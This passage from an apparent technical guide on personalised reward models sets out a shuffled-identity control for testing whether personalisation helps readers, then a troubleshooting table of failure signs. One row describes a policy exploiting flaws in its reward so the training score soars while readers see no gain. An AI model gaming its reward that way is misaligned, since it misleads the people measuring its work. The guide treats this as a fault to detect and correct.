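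The shuffled-identity control works for finished text too. Each reader sees two unlabelled sets of openings, one written for them and one written for another reader picked at random, and chooses the set they prefer. If readers choose their own set half the time, the personalisation does nothing for them. With 100 readers the standard error is five percentage points, so 60% would be fairly good evidence of a benefit. Even perfect personalisation wouldn't reach 100%, because some readers share tastes. In the three-openings example, two random readers have the same favourite 36% of the time, so the best possible score is 82%.

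### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The model does as well with shuffled identities | The gain came from size or training | Improve the pooled reward instead |
| A written profile works as well as personal weights | The weights add nothing to the profile | Keep one reward and give it the profile |
| The model predicts familiar users well but not new ones | It has too few training users, or too many weights for each | Recruit more annotators and share more of the reward |
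| Users with few comparisons do worse than with the pooled reward | The weights overfit a handful of choices | Keep the weights close to the average until more data arrive |
| Overall accuracy rises but one group's falls | The group is rare in the data, or the shared functions miss what it cares about | Collect more of its choices and refit the shared functions |
| Every model predicts badly, and people contradict themselves | The choices are mostly noise | Improve the instructions before adding rewards |
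| Predictions improve but readers don't prefer the text | The samples are too alike, or the policy ignores the reward | Check whether any sample suits the reader, then try another way of using the reward |
| The training reward soars but readers notice no improvement | The policy is exploiting flaws in the reward | Optimise less strongly and retrain the reward on the new outputs |
| Single openings improve but sets of ten repeat themselves | Training favours one high-scoring answer | Lower the optimisation strength or add a diversity term |
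| Outputs vary between readers but not for any one reader | Each reader's policy has become narrow | Reward variety within each reader's set |
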